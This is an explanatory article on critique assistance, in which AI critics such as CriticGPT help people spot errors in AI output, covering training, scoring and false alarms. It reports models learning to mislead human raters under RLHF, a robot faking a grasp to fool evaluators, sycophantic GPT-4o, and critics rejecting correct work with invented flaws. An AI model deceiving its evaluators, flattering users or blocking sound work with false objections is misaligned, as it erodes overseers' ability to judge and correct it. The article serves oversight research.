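# Critique assistance for human evaluation: whether AI critics find errors beyond their training data

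## What is critique assistance, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Critique assistance is a way to help people judge the output of AI systems. A language model, called the critic, reads a question and an answer and writes a critique describing what is wrong with the answer. The critique is usually several comments, each tied to a passage of the answer. A person reads the critique and then decides how good the answer is. Two groups at OpenAI did much of the founding work. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a critic that found faults in summaries. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviews computer code.

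### Ratings from people who cannot see the errors

Critics are needed because of how developers train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's outputs. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgements, then adjusts the first model until its outputs score highly. This lets people teach behaviour they can recognise but could not easily specify. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early demonstration in which a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human choices between pairs of video clips, which took one person less than an hour.

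The same announcement describes a failure in which a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned instead to hold its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The evaluators could not tell this from real grasping on the screen, so the training rewarded both. The researchers left the learning method alone and dealt with the problem by drawing thick white lines into the scene, which made depth easier to estimate. Critics are an attempt to give people who evaluate text and code similar help in seeing errors.

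When people evaluate written answers, the obstacle is usually time or expertise. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether an output is correct, whether a human rater approves of it, and how the reward model scores it. Training pushes up the reward model's score. If raters overlook subtle errors, the reward model misses them too, and training can raise approval without raising correctness.

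Their experiments seemed to show this happening. College students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and in a pilot they mostly did so by writing two or three simple tests. The researchers therefore rewarded a model for passing the two easiest tests of each problem. After training, human approval rose by 14.3 percentage points while correctness barely changed, and the students accepted wrong programs 18.3 points more often. On questions about long stories, with three minutes per question, one version of the training raised the rate of wrongly accepted answers from 41.0% to 65.1%.

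Aaryan Chandna and Lukas Fluri examined the code and report in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training behind these numbers had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the examples no longer held enough information to settle the question. The reward model never saw the stories, so the model being trained could only learn to sound right. When they restored the full stories and switched to a newer model, accuracy on the story questions rose from 49% to 72% and the effect disappeared. They re-ran only one of the three setups, without human raters. They did not retest the programming result, though about a third of its prompts had lost text too. The size of the effect in ordinary RLHF is therefore unknown, but Chandna and Fluri accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

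A deployed product provides similar evidence. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The company began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) partly attributes the behaviour to a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers. Users click on what they like, while paid raters look for mistakes, so this is evidence about weak feedback in general more than about careful rating.

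### The bet behind the critic

One response is to improve human judgement by selecting and training raters, giving them better interfaces, and structuring their deliberation. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) recommends such measures but expects them to fall short, because human judgement has limits that selection cannot remove. Scalable oversight methods use AI to help people judge AI output they could not reliably judge alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes the aim as a reliable training signal when human supervision is scarce or less capable than the system being supervised. Most of this work is still research, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

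The critic is the simplest of these methods. It relies on the assumption that checking a stated flaw is easier than finding it. If someone says that line 40 of a program divides by zero when the list is empty, a reviewer can check that line instead of searching the whole program. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) makes the more general assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour.

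Computer science offers an analogy. Suppose someone wants a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. With known methods, finding such a route can take exponentially long in the worst case, but anyone can quickly check a proposed route. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, extend the idea to human judgement. Write H for the verdict of a person with limited time, q for the question, x for an answer and y for a critique. Ordinary RLHF looks for an answer the person accepts:

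∃x H(q, x)

Adding a critic changes the condition:

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

There must now be an answer x that the person still accepts after reading any critique y. Most theorists believe this second form covers problems that the first cannot, although the person only does a quick check in either case. But this form assumes that the critic produces a damaging comment whenever one exists, and that the person recognises it as damaging and doesn't fall for a false one. Irving and colleagues present the mathematics as an analogy, and whether real critics and people come close to meeting these assumptions is an empirical question.

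The assumption also fails for some tasks. Leike and colleagues point to yes-or-no questions, where judging the answer is as hard as producing it, though they expect judging to be easier again when the answer must include an explanation. Saunders and colleagues give a harder case: evaluating a plan for solving climate change may require answers to complex economic questions, which may in turn depend on predictions about the climate. Some faults are also hard to put into words. And a misleading critique of a good answer can look just like a sound critique of a bad one, in which case it doesn't help the person judge the answer.

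Saunders and colleagues give an argument, which they call speculative, that critics may find errors the people who trained them missed. They imagine a common security hole that no human has yet discovered. People would wrongly label programs with this hole as secure, and a model trained on those labels would learn the same mistake. A critic might still describe the hole, and a person might recognise it from the description.

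Two older proposals take critique further. In debate, two models argue over a question and criticize each other's statements until a human judge can decide between them. In recursive reward modelling, people train an assistant on a simpler task, use it to help evaluate a more capable model, and repeat the step with that model as the next assistant.

Critique assistance gives a model's critique to a person, and the test is whether the person judges more accurately. This differs from self-correction, in which a model criticises its own answer and then rewrites it, and the test is whether the final answer improves. A note that lets a model repair its code may be useless to a reviewer who can't follow it. According to McAleese and colleagues, self-correction has worked more clearly when the model gets extra information along the way than when it has only its own answer.

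### A small example: the file-path check

McAleese and colleagues illustrate their critic with a short programming task, which is to write a Python function that opens a file at a given path only if the file is inside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT's solution first converts the path to an absolute one, which blocks the usual trick of using ".." to get outside a directory. It then checks whether the result starts with "/safedir" and raises an error if it does not.

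This test has an easily missed flaw because it compares characters rather than directories. The path "/safedir_private/keys.txt" also starts with "/safedir", so the function will open a file from a neighbouring directory that it should have protected. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) also reproduces CriticGPT's comment on this line. The comment was that the prefix test is insecure, that users could exploit it with similarly named directories or symlinks (entries that redirect to another location), and that the function "commonpath", which compares paths directory by directory, would be safer.

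A reviewer who had never thought of this can confirm it in a minute by creating a directory with such a name and calling the function. Critique assistance is meant to help in this way. The reviewer still has to check the suggested repair, though, because it closes only one of two holes. "Commonpath" does not follow symlinks either, so a link inside "/safedir" that leads elsewhere would still get through.

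The critic also flagged the same program's read-only file access as a possible source of vulnerabilities. The function indeed cannot write to files, but the task did not call for that, and read-only access is if anything safer. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the critic overstates the severity of such issues.

### Counting what a critique gets right and wrong

A critique can therefore fail by missing real errors or by including false or trivial complaints. Recall is the share of an answer's real errors that the critique mentions, and precision is the share of the critique's claims that are true. A hallucinated problem is a reported error that does not exist, and a nitpick is a true but unimportant complaint. A single complaint can be partly both, like the one about read-only files, which combines a trivial truth with an imaginary danger.

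Recall and precision tend to trade off. Suppose an answer has five real errors, and a critic makes ten claims about it, ordered from most to least likely to be right. The table shows what a reader gets by stopping after three claims, after six, or after all ten. Nitpicks count as true claims but not as real errors.

| Claims read | Real errors found | Nitpicks | Hallucinated problems | Recall | Precision |
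|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3/5 = 60% | 3/3 = 100% |
| First 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4/5 = 80% | 5/6 = 83% |
| All 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5/5 = 100% | 7/10 = 70% |

Of the last four claims, one identifies another real error, one is a nitpick, and two are invented. Whether adding them helps depends on who is reading. An expert may dismiss a false claim in seconds, while a less experienced rater may believe it and mark down a correct line. Precision also slightly overstates the quality of the long list because it gives full credit for nitpicks, and only half of the ten claims concern anything worth fixing.

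Recall is hard to measure because it requires a full list of the real errors, which nobody has for ordinary answers. Researchers work around this by having people insert errors deliberately or by collecting errors that an earlier reviewer caught, but neither set is a fair sample of the mistakes a critic will encounter in use.

### Four ways to be beyond the training data

Machine-learning models generally work best on inputs like those they were trained on. Inputs of a different kind are called "out-of-distribution". A critic is meant to help where human checking fails, so its value depends on how well it works on such inputs. The term covers at least four different situations.

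The subject matter may be new to the critic, as when a critic trained on Python programs has to review a history essay or medical advice. McAleese and colleagues use the term in this sense when they try their code critic on general questions.

The errors a critic reviews may differ in origin from those it was trained on. Most of CriticGPT's training material contained inserted bugs, which people had deliberately written into ChatGPT's code. Detected bugs, which ChatGPT made and a human rater had already caught, are more natural. They are also less severe on average, and easier to spot because someone has spotted them. A good score on them therefore does not show how well a critic finds natural errors that every reviewer missed.

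The model being critiqued may be stronger than the models that wrote the answers in the critic's training data. OpenAI observes that as ChatGPT becomes more accurate, its mistakes become more subtle. A critic trained on older answers may therefore face a kind of error that those answers rarely contained, even if the subject is the same.

Finally, the work may be longer or more open-ended. The programs in the CriticGPT study were mostly short, and the critic could not move between the files of a larger project. Some mistakes in real software come from how the parts fit together, even though each part looks fine on its own. A critic that attaches its comments to individual passages has no obvious place to report such a mistake.

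A critic can pass one of these tests and fail the next, and a single experiment may change more than one thing. When McAleese and colleagues moved from inserted to detected bugs, they changed the origin of the errors but still tested the critic on code. When they ran the critic on answers that a first rater had called flawless, they changed both the origin and the subject, because the errors were natural ones that a person had missed and most of the tasks were not code.

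## How is a critic trained, and how are its critiques scored?

A developer can train a critic to imitate critiques written by people, or can have people rate the critic's own critiques and reward it for the ones they prefer. Saunders and colleagues used imitation to train a critic of summaries, and McAleese and colleagues used human ratings to train a critic of code.

### Imitating human critics

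The 2022 critic worked on topic-based summaries, which cover one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. Contractors read over 2,000 short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages, and wrote more than 6,000 questions about such topics, each with a summary of up to a paragraph as its answer. They picked topics that required more than a keyword search. They usually also included a topic that the text did not cover, for which the right answer was empty.

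Around this task the researchers built five others, and they trained a single model on all six.

| Task | What the model reads | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Question (with the text) | A summary |
| Judge the answer | Question, answer | Yes or no: does the answer contain flaws? |
| Critique | Question, answer | A description of a flaw |
| Judge the critique | Question, answer, critique | Yes or no: is the critique valid and helpful? |
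| Refine with a critique | Question, answer, critique | A new answer that deals with the critique |
| Refine directly | Question, answer | A better answer |

In one example, a story describes a quiet king who does all the work himself, and it ends by thanking "Minecraft Steve". An answer summarizing the setting describes a medieval kingdom. The correct label for this answer is "flawed", and the critique is that it should mention the setting is a video game. The critique is helpful, and the refined answer places the kingdom in Minecraft.

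Most of these tasks need an existing answer, so the researchers collected the data in rounds. Contractors first wrote summaries, and a model trained on them wrote new summaries for contractors to rate and critique. A later model trained on those critiques wrote 8 to 16 critiques of each answer, and contractors marked the helpful ones. For topic-based summaries, the final training set contained about 15,000 critiques and 42,000 judgements of helpfulness.

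Contractors were instructed to describe one flaw per critique and avoid vague remarks such as "This answer could be better". They listed the most serious flaws first and rated each one's severity from minor to critical, with each level meant to be about twice as bad as the one below. They had to write at least one critique for any answer they rated below 7 out of 7. An answer with no critique counted as flawless, so an answer whose flaws a contractor overlooked entered the training data as flawless.

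The training itself was supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts a model so that it assigns a higher probability to the text that people wrote. Because one model learned every task, the researchers expected the critic to have access to whatever the answering model knew about its own mistakes. They could also turn the yes-or-no tasks into scores:

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

The critic always produced a critique when asked, even for a perfect answer, so the score for "contains flaws" could be used to decide whether to ask for one. The score for "helpful" could then be used to rank several critiques of the same answer.

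Contractors judged whether the critic's critiques of answers in which people had already found a flaw were helpful. They rated its critiques helpful more often than those from a general instruction-following model built on the same base, but less often than those written by people. Such judgements can be wrong, and no program can check a critique of a summary, so Saunders and colleagues added four artificial tasks in which a program could check the critique. In one, the model adds two six-digit numbers, and a critique has to name a wrong digit and give its correct value.

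Imitation also limits what a critic can learn. The researchers point out that their model was unlikely to produce a critique that no contractor would have written, which is a serious restriction if the aim is to find errors that people miss. Rating critiques is less restrictive, because a person only has to recognise a good critique when the model happens to produce one.

### Planting bugs in code

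McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT with the ordinary RLHF procedure, except that people rated critiques instead of answers. For most of the data, they added an initial step, which they call tampering.

Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. They described each bug as if they had caught it while reviewing the code. The researchers also asked them to verify that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts.

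Requiring the critic to miss a bug at least once in three tries is a fairly low bar. If a critic catches a certain bug 80% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one miss in three tries is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, so almost half of such bugs would pass. The researchers did not strictly enforce the rule, but they report that it made the bugs noticeably subtler, both for critics and for the research team. They updated the critic twice during the collection, so contractors had to get much of the data past ChatGPT and much of it past an early CriticGPT.

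The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code. Models wrote three of them, and the fourth, the "gold critique", was the contractor's own bug descriptions. Contractors tended to rate their own work more generously than independent raters did, although they occasionally found a model's critique more helpful than their own.

The researchers trained a reward model to predict the contractors' overall rankings. They then used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train a model of the GPT-4 family to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. This critic started from the same saved state as the ChatGPT model it was compared with, and was fine-tuned with less computing power. The final version of CriticGPT also searched over many possible critiques and used the reward model to choose among them.

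The critic could have learned to recognise signs of human editing instead of bugs, so the researchers tested for such signs by training classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models struggled, and performance improved smoothly with size, so the edits probably left no obvious signs. They could still have left subtle ones, because larger classifiers may have improved either by understanding the bugs or by picking up faint traces of the editing.

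### Why a known bug makes better training data

McAleese and colleagues give several reasons not to rely on ratings of critiques of ordinary ChatGPT code, though these would have been simpler to collect. Many ordinary answers contain no serious bug, so there is little for a critique to get right. Raters may be unable to verify an obscure claim, and they may overlook an important problem that every critique missed. They may then prefer one critique over another because of its style.

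Raters can do much of this with a simple check if they already know about a bug. In the earlier example, a program treated "/safedir_private" as if it were inside "/safedir". A rater who knows this only has to look for the flaw in each critique, instead of searching the program or testing every claim to decide which critique is better.

When two contractors compared the same critiques of low-rated code from real ChatGPT data, they often disagreed about which was better overall. They agreed significantly more when the code contained an inserted bug and they could read its description. They agreed most on whether a critique mentioned the known bug, and less on whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. The inserted bugs were also more severe on average, which may explain some of the improvement in overall agreement, since a critique that misses a severe bug is easier to reject.

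The researchers also trained some critics only on comparisons of unmodified code. Unsurprisingly, these critics did much worse on inserted bugs. They also did much worse on detected bugs, the natural errors that raters had caught in ChatGPT's work, even though their training material looked more like that code. Training on inserted bugs therefore seems to help critics find natural bugs too.

This result has weaker support than the main findings. GPT-4 scored the critiques in place of human raters, and the comparison applies only to the amount of training the researchers could do. They suspect that disagreement among raters produced a poor reward model, which misled the critic. But the scarcity of serious bugs in ordinary code could have had a similar effect, and the experiment does not separate the two causes.

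### From seven-point ratings to win rates

Contractors rated every critique on a form with scales from 1 to 7. The form uses "fake problem" for what the researchers elsewhere call a hallucinated bug.

| Question | Meaning of 1 | Meaning of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the critique point out the known bug? | Definitely missed | Definitely included |
| Does it miss any clear and severe problem? | Problems are missing | All problems mentioned |
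| Does it contain at least one nitpick? | No | Yes |
| Does it contain at least one fake problem? | No | Yes |
| How concise is it? | Very wordy | Very concise |
| How good is it compared with the others? | The worst | The best |

On the scales for nitpicks and fake problems, raters record how sure they are that a critique contains at least one, and a 4 means "I'm unsure". A critique with one invented bug and a critique with five can both receive a 7, so these ratings cannot give a critique's precision. They indicate how often a reader will meet at least one false claim, which is useful but tends to make long critiques look worse.

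Raters saw the four critiques side by side without knowing who or what had written them, and in the evaluations nobody rated their own. The researchers converted the ratings into preferences within each group of four, because people are more consistent when they compare critiques of the same code than when they rate critiques days apart. If one critique gets a 1 for comprehensiveness and another gets a 2, the second is preferred on that measure even though both are poor.

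McAleese and colleagues summarise these wins with Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. If critics A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the estimated chance that a rater prefers A's critique is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A is 100 points ahead, the exponent is −100/400 = −0.25, and 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56. A's probability of winning is therefore 1/1.56, or about 64%. Equal ratings give 50%, and a lead of 400 points gives 91%. Ties count as half a win for each side.

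Only the difference between two ratings is meaningful here. A critic could be rated far above another and still miss most bugs, so the researchers report the rate of bug inclusion separately.

The researchers also used the rate of missed bugs to test whether a bigger model could have replaced the special training. They compared trained critics of several sizes with ChatGPT models prompted to write critiques. They measured size by the computing power used in pre-training, the first and most expensive phase, in which a model learns to predict text. Larger ChatGPT models missed fewer inserted bugs, but the trained critics missed substantially fewer. Extending the trend, the researchers estimated that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute to match the trained critic, even when the critic did not use its search step.

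They call this extrapolation naive. It also concerns inserted bugs, which the critic had trained on and ChatGPT had not. The factor of 30 therefore measures the benefit of training on a specific kind of error, and it might be much smaller for naturally occurring bugs.

### Rewarding the reasons as well as the choice

Some recent work has returned to human-written critiques, mostly to train generative reward models. Such a model reads two answers to a question, writes a critique of both and picks the better one. Developers can use its choices as the reward when training a chatbot, so often no human reads the critiques.

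The usual training rewards a model only for choosing the right response. With two options, a model that guesses will be right half the time, and the training then reinforces whatever reasons it gave. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a request for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. A human expert preferred the second response, partly because the first left out the product's name and exceeded the limit. OpenAI's o3-mini also chose the second, but it praised the emoji and the clear labels, and it accepted the heading "Under 100 Characters" without counting. It matched none of the expert's four points, while the stronger model o3 matched three, yet training that rewards only the choice would have given both models full marks.

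Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found that 20 to 30% of the correct choices made by several leading models came with flawed critiques. They counted a critique as flawed if it had too little in common with a human critique of the same answers. This test is indirect, but in a small sample of 49 critiques that they had labelled by hand, it was more accurate than asking a model directly whether the critique was sound. GPT-5 mini gave the right verdict 86% of the time when it compared the critique's main arguments with a person's, and 49% of the time when asked directly.

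They then used this similarity as an extra reward in training. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) extend this idea by turning human critiques into explicit lists of points. Human critiques are expensive, and they had them for only 12,000 of their 60,000 pairs of answers. The other 48,000 pairs had just a label for the better answer. They used the smaller set to train a grader called MetaCritic, which can then assess critiques on all the pairs.

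MetaCritic has two parts. The first reads the question and both answers, then writes a rubric of one to five specific points that a good critique should make, such as "Response B's multiplication result is wrong". The second compares a critique with the rubric and labels each point as matched, missing or incorrect. A larger model, Qwen3.7-Max, prepared the training examples for both parts from the human critiques and the critic's early attempts.

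If m points match, u are missing and e are incorrect, the critique receives the score:

q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

If a rubric has four points and the critique gets two right, omits one and misstates one, then q = 4/(4 + 1 + 2), or about 0.57. A critique that ends in the wrong choice gets a reward of 0 regardless of q, and one that ends in the right choice gets 1 plus half of q, or about 1.29 in this case. Better reasons therefore increase the reward only when the choice is right.

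The rubric also helps when all of the critic's attempts fail. The critic makes eight attempts for each pair of answers, and if they all end in the wrong choice, they all earn zero. The training algorithm learns by comparing attempts, so it can't learn from eight identical scores. The critic then gets one of its failed critiques back, along with the rubric and its labels but not the correct choice, and tries once more. If the revision succeeds, it replaces the failed attempt.

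Meanwhile, the part that writes rubrics keeps training. On the pairs without human critiques, its reward is higher when its rubrics give higher scores to critiques that led to the right choice. After training, the critic works without MetaCritic.

Li and colleagues tested the method on two fairly small open models, using seven benchmarks of how well a model's choices match the preferred answers. The average score was 69.2 for Qwen3-4B and 70.3 for Gemma3-12B, compared with 65.9 and 67.4 after training on the choice alone. The gain depended on the rubric writer continuing to adapt to other kinds of questions after its initial training on human critiques. When the researchers froze it after that initial training, the averages were only about 66.2 and 66.7, close to those from training on the choice alone.

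Li and colleagues also ran a version of an experiment that McAleese and colleagues had considered ideal but too expensive, in which models are trained with and without help from a critic and then compared. They trained the same chatbot several times, with a different critic supplying the reward each time. The chatbot's score on a test of following exact instructions rose from 84.8 to 87.1 with the EnGRICH critic and fell to 83.7 with a critic trained only on choices. No human rater took part, so the result is evidence that the EnGRICH critic is a better automatic grader, but a person might still find its critiques no easier to use.

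### Agreement with human critiques

Li and colleagues adapt the matching method of *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* to measure how closely a model's critique agrees with a person's. GPT-5.5 splits the human critique into a checklist of three to seven points and the model's critique into separate claims. It then scores every pairing of a point with a claim, from 0 for no match to 1 for the same specific complaint. A program selects the set of pairings with the highest total score, using each point and each claim at most once so that a single broad remark can't count as a match for several points.

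If the total is M, the critique makes a claims and the checklist has h points, the agreement is:

F1 = 2M / (a + h)

If a critique makes six claims, the checklist has four points, and the matches are worth 2 in total, the score is 4/10, or 0.4. The researchers average this score only over cases in which every model compared made the right choice, so that the result reflects differences in the reasons.

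For Gemma3-12B, the full method averaged 19.4 out of 100, against 15.0 without the reward for rubric points. The share of correct choices that came with unreliable critiques, meaning those whose main arguments overlapped too little with the human ones, fell from 25.8% to 17.1%. The reward clearly brought the critiques closer to what people write, but they were still very different.

Part of the remaining gap may exist because people's critiques naturally differ. *HelpSteer3* (2025), which describes a companion to the dataset that supplied the human critiques, recommends feedback from three annotators because different people notice different faults, even when they agree on how good an answer is. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026) examined critiques of photographs and found that, for 8% of the pictures, three people's critiques were less similar to each other than unrelated texts are,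 by one common measure. Critiques of photographs depend more on taste than critiques of code do, and the measures differ, so this result doesn't set a ceiling for the EnGRICH score. But variation between people does make a low score hard to interpret, since the critic may have found real faults that the annotator left out.

Faults missing from the rubric are the most valuable ones for critique assistance to find, yet the EnGRICH training reward gives a critic no credit for reporting them. It also has no penalty for invented faults. The F1 measure lowers the score for both. A planted bug avoids this problem because it is known to exist even if every other reviewer overlooks it, but this method only works where someone can plant a bug.

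## Why do critics report problems that do not exist, and what reduces it?

McAleese and colleagues saw a trade-off between recall and precision throughout their project. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, and models that hallucinated more bugs also caught more real ones. A critic can therefore raise its recall just by being less selective about what it reports.

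False claims can be hard to dismiss when they are mixed with true ones. In one published sample, CriticGPT reviews a short encryption program that produces an authentication tag, which would let the recipient check that nobody had altered the message, and then throws the tag away. CriticGPT rightly objects to this, but it also objects that the program imports the pycryptodome library as "Crypto" rather than under its "preferred" name, "Cryptodome". McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of the comments is hallucinated. The comment about the import is the more likely one, since a sister package uses the name "Cryptodome". But that comment also correctly warns that an old, insecure library shares the name "Crypto", and a reviewer would have to read the documentation to separate the true warning from the false claim.

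### Critics that expect to find something

Training can bias a critic toward reporting flaws. Most of CriticGPT's training code contained inserted bugs, and its reinforcement learning used only prompts that asked for a critique, so it had little chance to learn when to report no problems.

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, measured a similar effect while training a model to check mathematical proofs. When they added difficult examples annotated by experts, most of them flawed proofs, the share of valid proofs that the model accepted fell from 66.1% to 56.8%. They then had models repair flawed proofs by following the experts' corrections, and added about 1,200 of the repaired proofs as sound examples. Acceptance of valid proofs rose to 81.4%, while the share of invalid proofs rejected fell only from 79.8% to 77.0%.

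What the prompt asks for can also affect how often a critic reports problems that do not exist. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) gave five models correct and buggy versions of short programs and asked whether each program met its requirements. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for a corrected program as well. GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of one set of 164 correct programs with the shortest prompt and 73.2% with the longest, while the number of buggy programs it accepted fell from four to none.

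Jin and Chen also sorted the model's reasons for 4,190 rejections of supposedly correct programs. In 48.2% of them, the model claimed a logic error, often without a counterexample. In another 14.1%, it added a requirement that the task did not contain. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

However, some of those programs were incorrect. Farrag (2026) found in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* that the tests released for the largest set of programs were never run, so any program that loaded counted as passing. Farrag repeated the study with six newer models and stronger tests. The models wrongly rejected 10.6% of correct programs when asked for only a verdict and 16.0% when also asked for an explanation and a fix.

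Even these figures were too high, because 77 of the 135 "correct" programs that at least one model had rejected with the longest prompt were actually defective. With corrected labels, the rates were 3.7% and 5.9%. These may be slightly too low, because Farrag searched hardest for defects in programs that a model had rejected. Asking for more than a verdict still produced more false alarms, but far fewer than the original study suggested. Most of the difference probably comes from the newer models and other changes in the set-up, because even with the original labels and scoring, the newer models rejected only about a third as many programs as the older ones had.

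Farrag converts the corrected rates into what a team could expect from 100 programs, 10 of them buggy.

| Expected result | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs rejected | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| Buggy programs rejected | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Fixes that pass the tests | None requested | 9.2 |

With the longer prompt, about 35% of rejections concern correct programs. If 30 of the 100 programs were buggy and the critic behaved the same way, that share would be 12%. A critic's precision therefore drops when it reviews better work. Asking the critic only for a verdict would avoid the extra false alarms, but critique assistance can't do this because the human evaluator needs the explanation.

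When models are not asked to look for flaws, they seem more likely to miss real ones than to report false ones. *RPCBench* (2026) tested whether 11 models would notice faulty premises in requests for recommendations. The models wrongly criticised only 24 of 4,400 sound requests, but they missed about half of the faulty ones. This task is too different from code review for a direct comparison, but the result suggests that reluctance to criticise lowers recall.

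### Force Sampling Beam Search

McAleese and colleagues wanted to control this trade-off without training a new critic for every setting. Their method, Force Sampling Beam Search, relies on the format of CriticGPT's critiques, in which each comment follows a quoted passage from the answer. It works as follows:

1. Force the critic to begin by quoting a passage, and sample 4 continuations.
2. Score the resulting critiques with the reward model and keep the best 2.
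3. Remove the marker that ends each critique, along with any last paragraph that quotes nothing. Force the critic to quote another passage, and sample 4 continuations of each.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been 4 rounds of sampling.
5. From all the critiques produced in any round, choose the one with the highest total:

total = reward score + λ × number of quoted passages

The first round produces 4 critiques. Each of the other three rounds extends 2 critiques in 4 ways each, adding 8 more. The search therefore selects from 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 candidates, which McAleese and colleagues write as 4 × (2 × 3 + 1).

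Forcing a quotation makes the critic comment on another passage when it might otherwise have stopped. The reward model helps remove critiques with weak additions. The length modifier, λ, sets how much worse a longer critique can be and still be chosen.

In an invented example, one candidate critique quotes two passages and has a reward score of 1.0, while another quotes four and scores 0.7. If λ is 0.1, the totals are 1.2 and 1.1, so the shorter critique wins. If λ is 0.2, they are 1.4 and 1.5, and the longer one wins. An extra passage raises the total as long as it lowers the reward score by less than λ.

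The researchers tried four values of λ, which gave critiques with an average of two, three, four and five quoted passages. They used the setting with four for the standard version of CriticGPT. Raising λ made critiques more comprehensive but also increased the rate of spurious claims. Only people working with the critic achieved a better trade-off between the two than the critic did at these settings.

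Without the search, the trained critic made more precise claims than ChatGPT, but its critiques of naturally occurring bugs could be less comprehensive. The search also made ordinary ChatGPT more comprehensive, but ChatGPT did not reach high precision at any setting. Training therefore determined which combinations of precision and comprehensiveness were possible, and λ selected one of them. McAleese and colleagues do not know which combination would be best for people who rate answers in RLHF.

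### A second model that checks the critique

The search relies on a reward model that predicts what raters will prefer, so a false claim that would convince them can still score well. Another approach is to train a model to check whether the reported problems exist, as Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) did for mathematical proofs in *DeepSeekMath-V2*.

Their critic, which they call a verifier, reads a problem and a proof, lists the issues it finds and scores the proof. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a generally sound one with minor errors or omissions gets 0.5, and a fatally flawed one gets 0. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs on the same scale. If s is the expert's score and s′ is the critic's, the reward in training was at first:

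R = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|)

R_format is 1 if the critic follows the required format and 0 otherwise. The formula does not depend on whether the issues are real. If a proof deserves a 0 because of a gap in step 7, a critic that gives it a 0 for an imaginary error in step 3 still receives the full reward.

The researchers then had experts grade the critic's analyses, and used these grades to train a "meta-verifier". It reads the problem, the proof and the analysis, and judges whether the reported issues exist and justify the score. Its grade, R_meta, became another factor in the reward:

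R = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta

If the meta-verifier detects that the error in step 3 is imaginary and gives the analysis a 0, the whole reward is now 0. On held-out proofs, the average grade of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the critic's scores remained as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier assigned these grades, and the critic had been trained to get high grades from it, so some of the gain may reflect what the meta-verifier accepts rather than more accurate analyses.

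Unlike the EnGRICH reward, a meta-verifier checks each issue against the proof itself, so it can give credit for a real flaw that no expert reported.

The meta-verifier can also ease the trade-off between recall and precision, because a developer can sample many critiques to raise recall and then use the meta-verifier to restore precision. As a hypothetical example, suppose a critic finds the flaw in a bad proof 30% of the time and invents a flaw in a good proof 10% of the time. If its attempts are independent, eight of them will find the real flaw in 94% of bad proofs but raise at least one false alarm on 57% of good proofs. If the meta-verifier discards 90% of the invented flaws and 10% of the real ones, those figures fall to 92% and 8%.

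Shao and colleagues used this combination to label new proofs for training. They sampled several analyses of each proof, had the meta-verifier assess every reported problem several times, and took the majority verdict. If enough of the analyses that gave a proof its lowest score passed this check, the proof received that score. If the check confirmed none of the reported problems, the proof received a 1. The researchers discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. This process replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and they report that its labels agreed well with expert judgements.

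Kong and colleagues later used a similar reward, but their meta-verifier compares each analysis with an expert's annotation of the same proof. A critic trained only to reach the right verdict rejected 67.3% of invalid proofs, and one trained with the extra reward rejected 72.1%. Both accepted about 66% of valid proofs. The gain is modest, and the test had only 94 proofs. Adding the repaired proofs to the training data reduced false alarms much more.

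Their final system reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every time. Compared with a single reading, this raised the rejection of invalid proofs from 77.0% to 85.0% and lowered the acceptance of valid ones only from 81.4% to 79.4%. If the mistakes had been independent across readings, just 19% of valid proofs would have passed all eight, so the critic must have kept making the same mistakes on the same proofs. Because mistakes repeat, extra readings cause fewer new false alarms than they would if mistakes were independent, but they may also find fewer new flaws.

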